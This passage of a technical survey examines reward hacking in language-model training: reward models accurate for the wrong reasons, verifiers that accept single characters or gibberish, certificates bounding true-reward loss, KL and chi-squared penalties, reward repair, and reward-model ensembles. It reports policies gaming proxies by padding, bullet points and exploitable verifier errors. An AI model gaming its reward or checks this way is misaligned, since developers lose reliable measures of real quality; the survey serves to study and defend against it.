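Even matching the subject may not be enough if the reward model gives the right answers for the wrong reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write out a justification before choosing between two responses. Two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues trained the same language model with each. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but average performance across general, science, coding and instruction-following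 tasks improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

They then used Gemini 3 Pro to compare the justifications with reference explanations. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had an unsound justification, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. In one illustration, a user's presentation went badly, and a reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because that reply has bullet points. If the policy learns to add bullet points, the reward model will keep giving its replies high scores even when they are no longer sympathetic.

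| Study | What the test measures | Correlation with the result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues | Accuracy on responses from an existing dataset | −0.51 |
| Razin and colleagues | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Razin and colleagues | Variance of the scores | 0.83 |
| Razin and colleagues | Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |
| Lai and colleagues | Accuracy, on three benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |
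| Lai and colleagues | Accuracy with a sound justification | 0.92 to 0.96 |

These figures come from small samples. Razin and colleagues compared only six reward models, and they caution that the negative correlations partly reflect the one they built to be accurate but slow. They measured the gain in true reward after one pass through the data, which is too early to reveal much about gaming. Lai and colleagues also compared only a few reward models, including two they had trained to give sound justifications, so the high correlations may not hold for others. The pair with nearly equal accuracy and opposite results is stronger evidence. It shows that benchmark accuracy can't rule out gaming, but not how often accurate reward models fail.

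### Tests that look for exploitable errors

Maths problems make it easier to see how a model with good test results can fail, because they have known answers. A *verifier* acts as the reward model and checks whether a response matches the known answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a small language model as a verifier to catch correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Training raised the share it caught from 49% to 62%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

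They then used this verifier in reinforcement learning. After about 450 training steps, the reward jumped, and the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish, and the verifier accepted them. The original test had used language models' attempts at the problems, so it gave little information about how the verifier would treat such responses. This is close to the cat-emoji example, except that here the policy actually learned to exploit the error.

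Huang and colleagues therefore tested published verifiers with 13 kinds of deliberately bad answers. General-verifier had the best results on the ordinary test but accepted 28.5% of answers that gave only a fake explanation of a solution. xVerify-3B recognized fewer correct answers but accepted 1.1% of the fake explanations. When they trained a policy with xVerify-3B, the verifier's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgement throughout training.

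The adversarial test didn't predict every outcome. Before its extra training, the small verifier already accepted 23.6% of empty symbols, but a policy trained against that version didn't exploit the weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect the policy wasn't strong enough to find it.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reach a similar conclusion from a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. In one study, reversing the rewards for a random 40% of questions lowered a model's final maths score only from about 76% to 72%. In another, a verifier that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%. A policy can learn to repeat a rewarded word, whereas random errors have no pattern for it to learn. The damage in the second study depended on how often the policy used the rewarded feature at the start and how much it gained by doing so, neither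 of which is measured by an error rate.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and adding adversarial tests. In one study they survey, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model that wrote the answers got stronger. That study didn't involve reinforcement learning, so the size of the effect during training is uncertain.

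The same advice makes sense for reward models, but it can't be followed entirely in advance, because the outputs that matter most don't exist until the policy has changed. Someone then has to judge those outputs by the true reward, which makes that part of the audit a form of monitoring.

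## What can be guaranteed when the proxy's error is bounded?

A low average error guarantees little because training can move a policy towards the few responses where the error is large. Two results give stronger guarantees by combining partial knowledge of the true reward with a measure of how far the policy has moved. If the proxy return rose enough relative to that distance, the true return can't have fallen. A proof like this, that a given policy hasn't lost true reward under stated assumptions, is called a *certificate*. Karwowski and colleagues assume a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, while Laidlaw and colleagues assume a correlation between them under the base policy.

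### The angle between two reward functions

A reward function is a vector with one number for each action in each state, so any two reward functions have an angle between them. Some differences between reward functions, such as a constant added to every score for a prompt, don't affect how they rank policies. Karwowski and colleagues therefore remove the part of each reward function that can't affect the ranking and measure the angle between what is left. This *projected angle* is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

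*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why simpler ways of comparing reward functions fail. Multiplying a reward function by 100 leaves its ranking of policies unchanged but puts it far from the original in ordinary distance. A reward function with tiny values is very close to its own negative, although the two rank policies in opposite orders. The paper defines a family of distances that avoid both problems, including the projected angle, and proves that each gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret.

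In the invented example, language models A and B trained against a reward model that overvalues padding. The reward model scores the short, thorough and padded replies 5, 8 and 9, and their true rewards are 6, 10 and 4. Subtracting the averages leaves −2.3, 0.7 and 1.7 for the reward model and −0.7, 3.3 and −2.7 for the true reward. The angle between these two lists is 93 degrees, so the reward model's scores have a very slight negative correlation with the true rewards.

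#### When the boundary turns a gain into a loss

Karwowski and colleagues also work out when following the boundary of the set of achievable visit counts can lower true reward. Picture the set as a room and the policy as a helium balloon, with the proxy pointing straight up. The balloon rises vertically until it reaches the ceiling, which slopes upwards to the left at 20 degrees. It then slides left along the ceiling, because that is the only way to keep rising.

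If the true reward points 10 degrees to the right of vertical, sliding left and slightly up still increases it, by about 0.17 per metre. At 30 degrees to the right, sliding decreases it at the same rate. Sliding has no effect at 20 degrees, which is the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the ceiling. If the true reward points to the left, it increases throughout the slide.

Theorem 1 in their paper applies the same geometry to any two policies, π and π′, with visit counts F and F′. Let J₁ be the return under the proxy, ‖R₁‖ the length of the proxy after projection, and ‖F′ − F‖ the square root of the sum of the squared changes in visit counts. Some true reward within an angle θ of the proxy ranks π′ below π exactly when

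(J₁(π′) − J₁(π)) / ‖F′ − F‖ < sin θ · ‖R₁‖

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance. It is greatest, at ‖R₁‖, when the policy moves straight in the proxy's direction. For a move at an angle φ to that direction, it is cos φ · ‖R₁‖. The least favourable true reward leans away from the move by the full θ, which puts the two φ + θ apart. If that is more than 90 degrees, the true return falls, and this is the same condition as cos φ < sin θ. (The paper states the theorem for angles up to 180 degrees, but it holds only up to 90, because the sine shrinks again after that.)

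Model A gained 2.0 points of proxy return over a distance of 0.85, which is 81% of the greatest possible rate. Since 0.81 is the sine of 54 degrees, A improved under every true reward within 54 degrees of the reward model. Model B gained proxy return at 96% of the greatest rate, so it improved under every true reward within 74 degrees. The true reward is actually 93 degrees away, so neither guarantee applies, and B's true return fell. An auditor who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 60 degrees would have approved B's run but not A's.

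### A rule for when to stop

Karwowski and colleagues use the theorem to decide when to stop training. Before accepting each update, the developer divides the proxy gain by the distance moved, and stops at the first update where the result is below sin θ · ‖R₁‖. No accepted update can lower the true return, as long as the true reward function is within θ of the proxy. Under steepest ascent, the gain per unit of distance never rises along the path, so all later updates would also fall below the threshold. This rule follows their Corollary 1. The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, so it would continue training exactly when it should stop.

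They tested the rule in the simulated environments where true reward had risen and then fallen in 19.3% of experiments. Because they had generated both reward functions, they could give the rule a correct angle, and it prevented every drop.

The early-stopping rule also stopped many runs that would have gone on to do well. The average loss of true reward from stopping early ranged from 10% in random worlds to 44% in grids with a cliff. In random worlds the median loss was about 0.1%, but in every type of environment some runs lost nearly all of their true reward. The rule is pessimistic by design and stops as soon as one possible true reward would fall, even if nearly all the others would keep rising.

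The rule stops too early if θ is set too high, which is safe but wasteful. If θ is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the policy can lose as much true reward as it would have without the rule.

The guarantee is also harder to obtain when a prompt has many possible responses. Suppose there are a million, their proxy scores have a standard deviation of 1, and training moves the policy entirely from one response to another that scores two points higher. The theorem guarantees an improvement only if θ is below 0.08 degrees. A true reward can reverse the order of those two responses and agree with the proxy on the other 999,998, which leaves the angle between the two rewards close to zero. Fluri and colleagues found the same problem with average error. The certificate is therefore most plausible for small tasks, or where knowledge about the reward's structure rules out isolated errors.

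### Correlation under the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues compute the ordinary correlation r between the proxy and the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. A reward function counts as a proxy only if r is above 0, and their base-policy standard for reward hacking applies only to such proxies. This condition excludes cases like optimizing the negative of the true reward, which would also make things worse but would not normally be called reward hacking.

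Unlike the projected angle, r depends on the base policy. The two reward functions are the same for models A and B, but r is 0.90 for A, because most of the long answers A writes before training are thorough, and −0.80 for B, because most of B's are padded. B's run loses true return, but it doesn't meet the full definition of reward hacking, because the reward model was never a reasonable proxy under B's base policy.

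#### The lower bound

Theorem 5.1 in their paper gives a lower bound on the improvement in true return. It measures the policy's distance from the base policy by the *chi-squared divergence*,

χ² = Σ (F′ − F)² / F

where F and F′ are the visit counts of the base policy and the new policy, each scaled to add up to 1. A policy that drops half of what the base policy does and does the other half twice as often has a χ² of 1. Dividing by F makes it expensive to move towards behaviour that was rare.

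The proof takes four steps.

1. Express both rewards in standard deviations from their average under the base policy.
2. Split the proxy into r times the true reward plus a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder averages zero and has a variance of 1 − r².
3. When the policy changes, the proxy gain is therefore r times the true gain plus whatever the remainder gained.
4. The remainder can gain at most its standard deviation times √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

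Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

The bound holds for any new policy, however it was trained, as long as the base policy gives some probability to everything the new policy might do.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives a tighter version by finding the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy:

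true gain ≥ r · proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − proxy gain²)

The table compares the two bounds for a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation. All gains are in standard deviations under the base policy.

| χ² | Guaranteed true gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed true gain, tighter version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 5.3 | 0 | 0 |
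| 10 | −0.42 | −0.41 |

The proxy gain is never greater than √χ², so no policy can achieve this gain with a χ² below 1. Both bounds reach zero when χ² is 1/(1 − r²), or about 5.3. Above that value, r alone can't rule out a loss, because some true reward with a correlation of 0.9 with the proxy ranks the new policy below the base policy.

The threshold restates the angle theorem. A correlation r is the cosine of an angle, so √(1 − r²) is that angle's sine, and the lower bound is positive exactly when the proxy gain divided by √χ² exceeds this sine. The two certificates therefore use the same inequality but measure distance differently. Karwowski and colleagues weight all responses equally, while Laidlaw and colleagues weight them by how often the base policy gives them.

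The weighting makes a large difference for model A. Its proxy gain was 1.66 standard deviations and its χ² was 3.0, so the first bound guarantees a true gain of at least 1.0 standard deviations, or 1.6 points. The actual gain was 2.0 points. The angle theorem couldn't guarantee any improvement for this run because it weights padded answers, which A rarely wrote, as heavily as the others.

The certificate also fails when r is wrong. If an auditor measured r on A's base policy and used it for B, the bound would guarantee B a true gain of 1.1 standard deviations, but B lost 1.6.

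Even with the correct r, the bound may not guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct, for every correlation between 0 and 1, a task where some policy beats the base policy on both rewards but the lower bound is never positive. The bound is also much weaker for policies that favour responses the base policy rarely produces. A policy that gives half its probability to a response the base policy produces once in a million attempts has a χ² of about 250,000. At a correlation of 0.9, its proxy gain would have to exceed 218 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement.

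### Why limiting action probabilities isn't enough

Developers usually penalize a policy for choosing actions with different probabilities from the base policy, as the KL penalty in language-model training does. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in tasks with many steps, such penalties can't in general guarantee a true return at least as high as the base policy's. For any divergence in a broad family and any increasing function used to scale the penalty, they construct a task where some policy scores better than the base policy on the proxy minus the penalty but has a lower true return (Theorem A.5).

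Small changes in behaviour can add up over many steps. In the core of their construction, an agent starts in a good state and at each step either stays there or moves to a bad state that it can't leave. The proxy gives the bad state a higher reward than the good one. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the base policy has a 1% chance of leaving the good state at each step. Raising that chance to 2% changes the action probabilities by only 0.004 nats of KL divergence, but it raises the discounted share of time in the bad state from 50% to 66%. A chi-squared penalty on visit counts captures this shift between states.

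The glucose example is more realistic. The policy decides how much insulin to give a simulated patient with diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has action probabilities close to the base policy's, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

For a language model that answers in one step, the two kinds of divergence are identical. They can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because the environment's responses then affect which states the agent reaches.

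### Testing the penalty in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on both kinds of divergence in five environments: glucose control, highway traffic, pandemic restrictions, a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and language-model training. In the last, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The table shows median true returns over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

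| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | χ² penalty on action probabilities | χ² penalty on visit counts | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as action penalty | not tested |

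Optimizing the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy in all five environments. With the visit-count penalty, it beat the base policy in all five and came close to training on the true reward in two. In the pandemic task it recovered only about a tenth of the possible improvement. The language model was not trained on the larger reward model because a policy could game that one too, so the "true" returns in the last row come from another proxy.

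These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, chosen using the true reward. In the traffic task, a quarter of the best weight led to a true return of −54.35, almost as bad as having no penalty. The theoretically recommended weight is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so it can never be more than one standard deviation. But in the glucose task, a weight of one standard deviation gave −113.3, well below the base policy. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees an improvement only if the finished policy's bound is above zero. The bound therefore still needs to be checked after training with the recommended penalty.

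Checking the guarantee requires estimating χ², which nobody can compute exactly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second neural network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. Its output gives the ratio of how often the new policy visits a state and action to how often the base policy does, and it was close to the exact ratio in the glucose task. To keep training stable, they discarded the top and bottom 1% of these ratios before averaging. This is sensible for training but risky for checking the guarantee, because the highest ratios come from behaviour that was rare under the base policy, and ignoring them can make the new policy seem closer to the base policy than it is.

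*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains the policy against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation r. In five environments, its policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. But the correlation limits the true reward only where the base policy goes. Elsewhere the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily low, so this approach also needs a base policy with broad coverage.

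### Where θ and r would come from

Both certificates depend on a number that relates the proxy to the unknown true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data, or directly from expert judgements of the true reward. For r, Laidlaw and colleagues show that a reward model whose average squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 10% of the true reward's variance has a correlation of at least 0.9, but measuring that error also requires true reward labels.

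#### How many labels r needs

To estimate r, developers could sample responses from the base policy, have a trusted grader score them, and correlate these scores with the reward model's. The grader has to give numerical scores rather than rankings. If the scores follow a roughly normal distribution and the sample correlation is 0.9, then 100 labels give a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 0.93. At the lower end of this interval, the bound stops guaranteeing an improvement at a χ² of 3.7, compared with 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9. With 1,000 labels, the interval narrows to between 0.89 and 0.91. Even 1,000 labels is far fewer than the millions of examples that guarantees based on average error can require.

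The normal assumption leaves out the hardest case, in which the reward model makes rare but very large errors. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on one response in 10,000, which it overvalues by 50 standard deviations of the true reward. Then r is really 0.89, but a sample of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of missing every overvalued one, in which case the measured correlation would be 1. The penalty in the bound is zero when r is 1, so if a policy moved towards the overvalued responses, its whole proxy gain would appear to be a gain in true reward. With the correct r, the bound for the same move is about zero. Developers can reduce this risk by capping the reward model's scores, which limits how much a rare response can distort the correlation.

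Random errors by graders usually lower the measured correlation, which makes the certificate more conservative. But if the graders and the reward model both overrate padded responses, the measured correlation will be too high, and collecting more labels from the same graders won't correct it.

Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to one prompt is harmless, but it can unnecessarily lower the correlation r across prompts. Developers can avoid this by subtracting each prompt's average score under the base policy, but this requires several true labels per prompt.

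#### Why θ is harder to estimate

With one prompt and one response, the cosine of the projected angle is the correlation under a policy that picks every possible response with equal probability. A few hundred true labels would therefore be enough to estimate θ roughly as well. For a language model, though, nearly all of those labels would be for random strings of tokens, so the estimate would mostly reflect how the reward model scores such strings.

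In tasks with many steps, developers also have to remove the part of the reward that can't affect the ranking. That part depends on how the environment responds to actions. *STARC* gives ways to remove it when both reward functions are available. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that exact distances can be computed only in environments small enough to list every possible transition. In larger environments, developers have to approximate the distances from samples, which adds error to θ.

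#### What happens when the policy changes

The angle θ doesn't depend on the policy, so it remains valid throughout training as long as the environment stays the same. The correlation r is defined under the base policy and doesn't have to hold under the trained policy, because χ² accounts for the change in policy. In model A's run, the correlation falls from 0.90 under the base policy to 0.30 under the trained policy, but the certificate is still correct.

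The drop in correlation matters if developers use the trained policy as the base policy for a second run. They would have to measure r again, because the guarantee would not hold if they reused the old value of 0.90. At a correlation of 0.30, the bound guarantees very little. A proxy gain of one standard deviation would no longer guarantee any improvement in true reward once χ² reached 1.1. Developers would also have to measure r again after changing the mix of prompts, since that changes which states the base policy visits.

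Karwowski and colleagues sketch a procedure that uses true labels only when needed. Training follows the current proxy until an update fails the angle test. The developer then consults an expensive source of information about the true reward to get a better proxy and a smaller bound on the angle. Training then resumes. They prove that this procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward. The proof assumes that each new bound is correct and that the bounds shrink towards zero, so it relies on a source that can eventually reveal the true reward's exact direction.

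### Correcting the proxy instead of bounding its error

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* changes the proxy itself by adding a correction learned from comparisons with a reference policy. Each round of the method trains a policy on the repaired reward, collects new comparisons, and updates the correction to fit all the preferences so far. The training objective keeps the correction near zero on pairs that the original proxy already ranks correctly, since the proxy may be wrong about only a few situations.

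This procedure has its own certificate, which doesn't require θ or r. If the trained policy doesn't change from one round to the next, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The trained policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so under that reward none of its trajectories contains a mistake, and none ranks below any of the reference policy's. The repaired reward agrees with all the human preferences, so people don't prefer any of the reference policy's trajectories to the trained policy's. If people judge trajectories by how far the agent's actions fell short of the best available ones, the trained policy must then be at least as good on average.

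The assumptions are strong. The preferences must contain no errors, and people must judge actions by how far they fall short of the best ones, which the paper acknowledges is doubtful when people compare whole trajectories. The comparisons must also cover every trajectory that either policy can produce. That may be possible in a small grid, but a language model can produce far too many responses for the comparisons to cover.

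The experiments used weaker conditions. They covered the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks, with preferences simulated from the true reward with some random error. Within the budgets tested, the method matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks, including optimizing the uncorrected proxy with the penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues. Its policies also outperformed the reference policy in every task, and the method still did well when the reference was randomly initialized. That is an advantage over a penalty, which ties the new policy to the base policy's behaviour and so works poorly when that behaviour is bad.

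Simulated preferences make the task easier because their errors are random. Human raters may make some of the same mistakes as the proxy's designer, in which case their comparisons wouldn't reveal those mistakes.

With longer training on the repaired rewards, true returns stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance eventually got worse in the glucose task. The comparisons had corrected the proxy for policies from earlier rounds, and further optimization led to behaviour that nobody had compared with the reference.

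## Does disagreement among reward models reveal gaming?

Both certificates depend on a number that developers can get only from true reward labels. Measuring disagreement among reward models requires no such labels. Developers train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and score the same responses with each. If two members give a response different scores, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement doesn't show that the score is right, because all the members may be wrong in the same way.

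### Four ways to use an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the ensemble members' scores into one reward: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a weight λ times the variance of the scores. Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and flag responses on which the members disagree, so that someone can read them.

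In the invented example below, five members score three responses to the same prompt, and λ is 0.5.

| Response | Members' scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | 4, 4, 4, 4, 14 | 6.0 | 4 | −2.0 | 4 |
| Sound | 5, 5, 5, 6, 5 | 5.2 | 5 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Padded | 8, 8, 8, 9, 8 | 8.2 | 8 | 8.1 | 3 |

If the policy has found only the off-topic and sound responses, the average gives the off-topic one a higher reward because a single member scores it far too high. The other two rules give the sound response a higher reward, and a flag for high variance would catch the off-topic one. Once the policy finds the padded response, all three rules give it the highest reward, although it is the worst of the three responses. The members' scores for it barely differ, so the variance flag would miss it.

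Ensembles work only if the members' scores are on a common scale, and ordinary training doesn't ensure this. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that human comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt, so one member might score every answer to a prompt five points higher than another. The lowest score would then nearly always come from the same member, and the variance would mostly reflect the constants. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small term in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

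### What disagreement measures

Write the score that member j gives a response as

score = true reward + shared error + individual error of member j

The shared error is the part that all members have in common. Suppose the individual errors average zero and are independent of each other and of the shared error. Averaging J members leaves the shared error as it was and divides the variance of the individual part by J:

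variance of the average's error = shared variance + individual variance / J

Disagreement depends on the differences between ensemble members' scores. The true reward and the shared error are the same for every member, so both cancel when we subtract one score from another. The variance among the members' scores therefore estimates only the variance of their individual errors.

If the shared error and each member's own error both have a variance of 1, a single reward model's error has a variance of 2. The average of 5 members has an error variance of 1.2, and the average of 100 members has 1.01. The members would disagree just as much if the shared variance were 0 or 50.

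Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of members. If ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors, J members reduce the error as much as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones would. In the example, ρ is 0.5, so 5 members count as 1.7 independent ones and 100 count as 1.98. At that correlation, the effective number stays below 2 however many members the ensemble has.

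They also prove that nobody can work out the shared error from the members' scores alone. If a function of the response averages zero over the possible responses to a prompt, adding it to the true reward and subtracting it from the shared error changes none of the scores, and so none of the statistics computed from them. This extends the earlier argument about two possible true rewards to an ensemble. The five members' scores for the padded response fit equally well with the members sharing an error and with users really valuing the response at 8.

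Disagreement is also a noisy measure of error on a single response. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that with an ensemble of five reward models and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. For a single response, the estimate can easily fall anywhere between an eighth of the real variance and almost three times as much. Averaging over 1,000 independent responses reduces the relative error to about 2%. A small ensemble is therefore much better at showing that disagreement has risen during a training run than at flagging individual responses.

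### An ensemble is still a proxy

The average, the lowest score and the penalized average each assign one number to every response, so each is itself a proxy reward. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues therefore implies that each is almost certainly hackable.

The correlation certificate of Laidlaw and colleagues can be used to estimate how much an ensemble might help. Suppose the true reward has a variance of 4 under the base policy, and the errors have the variances above and are uncorrelated with the true reward. The correlation with the true reward is then 0.82 for one reward model, 0.88 for an average of five, and 0.89 for an unlimited ensemble. If the proxy gain is one standard deviation, the certificate rules out a loss of true reward up to a χ² of 3 for one model, 4.3 for five, and 5 for an unlimited ensemble. A few extra members therefore let the policy move noticeably further from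 the base policy under the certificate, and the rest add little. But these limits depend on the variance of the error the models share, which their disagreement doesn't reveal.

### Two early experiments

Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on the same comparisons. The models in each ensemble differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward and supplied the comparisons. In one version of the experiment, they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters.

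They then optimized a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% when the training data included wrong labels. With wrong labels, optimizing the average still led to *overoptimization*, in which the true reward peaks and then falls. Using the lowest score or the variance penalty prevented it.

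In reinforcement learning, these two methods reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final true reward. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, as one would expect if the error that members share soon dominates.

Disagreement also grew during training in the experiment. When the policy optimized the average of members trained on correct labels, the variance among the members almost tripled. With wrong labels, it started much higher and grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. A monitor would check for this kind of increase, but with the variance penalty, variance in the wrong-label runs rose by only about 20%.

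The penalty worked, but it also makes disagreement less useful for detecting gaming. A policy trained to avoid disagreement moves towards responses on which the reward models agree, including any that they all score too highly. Low disagreement at the end of such a run is partly a result of training for it.

The random mislabelling favoured ensembles. Real raters may share biases, and every member trained on their comparisons can learn them.

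#### Members with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues studied three tasks. They used comparisons by human raters for two of them, summarizing Reddit posts and acting as a helpful assistant. In the third, the policy learned to write summaries consistent with a news article. The researchers pretrained five copies of a language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

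The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet on this task and the assistant task, two models from different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different responses, out of 16, more than half the time. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy were more alike, and they scored each other's top-scoring responses too highly.

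An ensemble therefore helped more when its members came from different pretraining seeds than when they shared one. In best-of-n sampling for Reddit summaries, responses chosen by the different-seed ensemble's average score beat the base policy's 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for the shared-seed ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was also least common with different pretraining seeds.

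These ensembles still didn't prevent every kind of gaming. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant responses in the human comparisons. After training against the ensemble, they made up about half of the policy's responses. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them less likely to contradict the article. Policies trained against individual members generally changed in the same directions, so the ensemble offered little protection against these changes.

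Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles express uncertainty fairly well near the boundary between good and bad responses in their training data, but express too little far from it. Reinforcement learning can lead the policy to produce responses unlike any in that data, where every ensemble member extrapolates the same pattern and errs in the same direction. Disagreement may therefore be least reliable after strong optimization, when developers need it most.

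### How much can a search gain from errors?

Afrin and Shihab derive guarantees for best-of-n sampling with an ensemble's average score. Let v be an upper limit on the variance of the average's error, in a sense explained below. They prove that, apart from a constant for the prompt, the score of the chosen response exceeds its true reward by at most

√(2v · ln n)

on average. The expected loss in true reward, compared with the best of the n responses, is at most twice that.

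In the proof, the chosen response's error is at most the largest of the n errors, which has an expected value of at most √(2v · ln n). The chosen response also scored at least as high as the response with the highest true reward, so the loss in true reward is at most the difference between their two errors. That difference is at most the gap between the largest and smallest of the n errors.

If the shared and individual variances are both 1, v is 2 for one reward model, and the limit on overstatement at n = 32 is 3.7. The limit falls to 2.9 for an ensemble of five and 2.6 for an unlimited ensemble. At n = 1,024, the unlimited ensemble's limit is back to 3.7, so searching 32 times as many responses raises the limit by as much as averaging can lower it.

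The guarantee requires large errors to be at least as rare as they would be under a normal distribution with variance v. A low measured variance doesn't establish this, since a sample can miss rare but large errors like the one in the cat-emoji example.

Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that use earlier scores to choose what to try next. The errors must still average zero, and large errors must still be rare, given everything the search has already found. They warn that repeated policy training can break these conditions, because it moves the policy towards responses that the ensemble overrates.

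#### Measuring the shared error

Estimating the error that all ensemble members share requires an outside measure of quality. Developers often use a stronger reward model, but its errors distort the estimate. If they are independent of the ensemble's errors, they look exactly like shared error, because every member is compared with the same wrong value. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the ensemble average had a true error variance of 0.625, but this appeared to be 1.63 when the outside measure had an error variance of 1.

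Two outside measures with independent errors solve this problem. An evaluator can measure the ensemble's error against each one and take the covariance of the two results. The outside measures' errors cancel on average, and the simulation gave 0.623.

This comparison can also understate the shared error. If the outside reward model favors long answers as much as the ensemble does, that bias disappears from the difference between their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this. Their larger reward model, trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, indicated less gaming than PaLM 2 did, a language model not trained on those comparisons.

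Independent measures may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found that their rankings correlated at 0.42 on maths answers and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

#### Tests with real reward models

The main test used five reward models from three families to choose among 32 answers to each school maths problem, where the correct answer was known. A small language model that was bad at maths wrote the answers, and a perfect selector would have found a correct one for about 37% of the test problems. Choosing by the average score of all five reward models found one for 10%, which was 2.8 percentage points better than the reward models did individually (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). The average also overstated the quality of the chosen answers less than individual reward models did. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement did no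 better than the plain average, within the margin of error.

In another test, four reward models from three families had such correlated errors that they were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. Afrin and Shihab had to measure those errors against a single outside reward model, so the real number may be higher.

They also derive a certificate that doesn't assume thin-tailed errors but needs a fixed range for the scores and two suitable outside measures. With 80 pairs of maths answers, the typical estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. The certificate guaranteed nothing in any of the 855 cases they tried, and they calculate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. The theory explains well what an ensemble can't fix, but doesn't yet give developers a practical way to certify one.

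### Penalizing uncertainty

Hahami and colleagues show that the three ways of combining scores are special cases or approximations of one formula:

combined reward = −β · ln(average of exp(−score / β))

This approaches the average score as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the average minus (variance / 2β).

The variance penalty in the table at the start of this section corresponds to a β of 1. It gave the off-topic response −2, which is lower than any member's score, because five scores with one outlier are far from normally distributed. The exact formula gives 4.2. For the padded response, the exact formula gives 8.1, so it doesn't correct an error that the members share. Hahami and colleagues stress that any such penalty is only as good as its uncertainty estimate.

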